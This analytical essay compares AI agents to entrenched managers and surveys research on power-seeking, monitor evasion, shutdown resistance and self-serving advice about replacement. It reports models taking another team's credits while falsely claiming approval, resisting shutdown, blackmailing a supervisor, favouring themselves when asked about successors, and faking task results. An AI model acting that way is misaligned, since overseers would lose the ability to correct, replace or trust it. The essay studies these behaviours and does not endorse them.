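The agents seem to have been pursuing a good score rather than property. They still gained a great deal of power in pursuit of that narrow goal, so denying agents property would probably do little to keep them weak. A penalty on gaining power, such as attainable utility preservation, would at least address the problem directly.

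Some philosophers doubt that most agents have good reason to seek lasting power. Joe Carlsmith argues that an agent has reason to do so only if it cares about results far enough ahead to have time to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code may have no use for extra computers. The agent must also prefer trying to gain power to doing its job normally, given the chance of failure and any reluctance to break rules. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals, and that one of them could be respect for what people want.

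These are good reasons to expect little power-seeking in short jobs, the kind researchers have mostly tested, but weaker reasons to expect little of it from an agent whose job is to grow a company over five years.

### What the overseer can't see

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that whoever supervises AI agents faces the same two problems that economists study in people. One is hidden action, where the principal can't see how the agent did the work. The other is hidden information, where the agent knows something about itself or the job that the principal doesn't.

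Rauba and colleagues write mainly about an AI supervisor that divides a job among other agents, but their reasons also apply to human supervisors. An agent reads material that its supervisor never sees. Its behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Its explanation of a decision may also leave out much of the reasoning that led to it.

Some agents' reports are also wrong. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, one of the Gemini models described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. The researchers don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, but the report would have misled an overseer who read nothing else.

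Overseers of AI agents have a great advantage over a board because they can often read the agent's reasoning as well as its report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. These models needed to reason in written language on hard tasks, which made monitoring likely to work.

The monitoring systems varied in quality. A METR researcher who played a misbehaving model at Anthropic disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. A board has no access to its chief executive's private thoughts, so AI agents are easier to supervise than managers in this respect, as long as their written reasoning remains a reasonably reliable guide to what they do.

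### Resources within reach

An agent can spend from any account that its principal connects. In one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, a team needed 500 more credits to keep a cloud service running. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 had the same opportunity to take another team's credits, and neither model owned anything. GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

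An agent that takes another team's budget entrenches itself in Shleifer and Vishny's sense only if it uses the resources to make itself harder to replace, as with the railroad upgrade in their theory. It might, for example, organise a company's records so that only it could use them. None of these tests measured this kind of entrenchment. Azarm and colleagues did look for a cruder version, in which a model sets up lasting access for itself, and found it very rare.

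METR asked whether agents inside the AI companies could set up a group of agents that ran without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more durable versions to become substantially more plausible within months.

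### Copies, models and suppliers

A manager in Shleifer and Vishny's model gains bargaining power only by being better than his best replacement. A company can replace an AI agent with an equally able copy of the same model, so the agent would gain no leverage by overinvesting in its own speciality.

A new copy may still lack what the old one learned on the job, like someone who takes over from a secretary with a private filing system. The company can prevent this fairly cheaply by requiring agents to keep records that people and other agents can use.

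Copies of a model also share its faults, so if the problem lies in the model, the company needs a different one. Switching can be expensive even when a good alternative exists. Suppose a company has built its purchasing system around one supplier's model. A rival's model is equally good and costs the same, but adapting and retesting the system would cost $10 million. If the company plans five years ahead (ignoring interest), its supplier can charge almost $2 million a year extra without making it worthwhile to switch.

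This is dependence rather than entrenchment by the agent, which may have done nothing to cause it, and the extra $2 million goes to the supplier. Narrower permissions and closer monitoring can restrain an agent that is trying to protect its position, but they don't reduce the cost of changing suppliers. To reduce that cost, a company would need to keep a second model ready, much as a board keeps a good deputy.

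Hadfield and Koh give several reasons why firms might come to depend more on one supplier of AI agents. Agents produce data as they work, which developers can use to improve them, and a company can copy each improvement to all its agents. This favours large companies. Many firms may also end up using copies of the same agent, which would make the same mistakes at all of them at once. Hadfield and Koh present these as possibilities and don't measure how far firms already depend on one supplier.

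People can also hand over decisions because the AI system makes them well. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which it was close to optimal to let the system decide alone whenever it was confident enough. A company that worked this way might eventually lose the employees who used to check facts. The best human replacement would then be worse than before, so the system would be harder to replace even though it had not tried to entrench itself.

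### Resistance to being switched off

Managers influence whether they are removed mainly through the board, by helping to choose directors and controlling much of the information directors receive. Most AI agents have no comparable position. Researchers have instead tested whether models obey an instruction to stop and whether they give honest advice about their own replacement.

The best-known test of shutdown resistance is in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). The researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to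 95% of the time.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate of interference fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. But Schlatter and colleagues report that some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, so an instruction that works in one form may fail in another.

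In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) attributed the models' resistance to conflicting instructions, which told them both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the researchers explained exactly how to allow the shutdown, resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased resistance if the models valued survival. Schlatter's team also thinks a drive to finish the task is a more likely explanation than self-preservation, according to ScienceAlert.

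Thorstad points out that this is one study of one task, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one model. The evidence that models want to survive is weak. But people often give unclear instructions, and a company that needs to stop an agent urgently may not have time to find the right wording.

Azarm and colleagues counted another kind of refusal separately from power-seeking. They sent models a security alert, with the correct code, that told them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast complied. The reason given for refusing was usually that the alert might be fake. This is generally a sensible precaution, and the researchers had no way to send the kind of message that Claude's replies described as trustworthy. Still, an agent that decides for itself whether an order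 to stop is genuine has some control over its own removal.

In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 4 read fictional company emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Rauba and colleagues cite the wider study as evidence that other leading models also misbehave when they face replacement. The test shows that a model can put pressure on the person who decides whether to shut it down, but the researchers had given it both a motive and the information it used as leverage.

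### Advice about a replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of managerial entrenchment in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered twice, once in the role of the current system and once as the newcomer. The facts were the same both times, so if a model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second, its advice had changed with its role.

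Thirteen of the models reversed themselves in this way in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Scenarios in which its advice favoured itself in both roles |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning | 77.7% |

When models played the current system, they often invented switching costs that they dismissed when they played the newcomer. The bias was strongest when the newcomer was only slightly better, as one would expect from Shleifer and Vishny's theory, in which managers get away with investments that a board can't easily judge. The bias persisted in a version where the current system was a known security risk.

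A model that plays a role may be arguing for the side it was given, as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the scenarios as outsiders. The models' advice as newcomers was usually close to their advice as outsiders, but their advice as incumbents was often far from it. So most of the bias came from the incumbent role, though this comparison can't show whether the model was protecting itself or playing its assigned role.

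The researchers then used real model names and published test scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, even though Claude had the better scores. A company that asks its current model whether to change suppliers may therefore get advice that favours its current supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, often accepted replacement by models with worse scores, so its low rate in the table may reflect deference more than good judgement.

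Newer models are not consistently better or worse. GPT-5.2 was far more biased than GPT-5.1. But in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts, while two Gemini 3 models took the most. The developer and the details of the test seem to matter more than the release date. None of these studies covers the newer models these companies have since released.

### Staged tests and real use

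When METR assessed AI companies' agents, it gave little weight to staged demonstrations and relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or appear to finish, the work. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

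METR published that finding before it investigated the Hugging Face incident. The incident doesn't clearly contradict the finding, because the agents seem to have wanted a passing score rather than a lasting position. But it shows that an agent can do serious damage outside its test environment without planning to hold on to power.

Staged tests can also make models look safer than they are, if models recognise a test and behave better. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model had recognised the test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model could do so without writing it down. When Migliarini and colleagues told one reasoning model that it was taking part in an evaluation, its rate of self-serving advice fell from 33% to 20%.

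### How far managers are a guide to AI agents

Hadfield and Koh observe that an AI agent has no natural dislike of work and that designers may be able to train it not to shirk, so there is less reason to expect agents to choose a quiet life. Some agents still behave in ways that outwardly resemble shirking. Grok 4 Fast tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five attempts, and two GPT-5 models sometimes faked the results that a finished task would have produced.

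Developers can also test, retrain and inspect a model in ways that a board can't with a chief executive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, for example, put each model through 168 trial runs. Many agents also keep no memory from one job to the next, which makes it hard, but not impossible, for them to pursue a lasting aim. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave notes for later versions of itself.

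Other differences make agents harder to control than managers. They work quickly and in large numbers. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the July incident and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Agents can already complete some software projects that would take experts weeks, and a supervisor who couldn't have done the work may be unable to check it. But METR found agents much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents, skills that an entrenched manager needs.

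The usual penalties and rewards also have little influence on AI agents, as Kolt argued. Hadfield and Koh doubt that the law can always hold the user responsible instead, since the user may have been unable to foresee or prevent what the agent did. Severance pay, which Shleifer and Vishny suggested as a way to make managers less afraid of dismissal, would have no effect on an agent without money.

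A change of wording may have a similar effect. When Migliarini and colleagues described the newcomer as a fine-tuned version of the current system, the rate of self-serving advice fell from 77% to 68% in one model and from 33% to 17% in its reasoning version. The rewording is easy, but they warn that it could make a model look safer without removing the cause of the bias.
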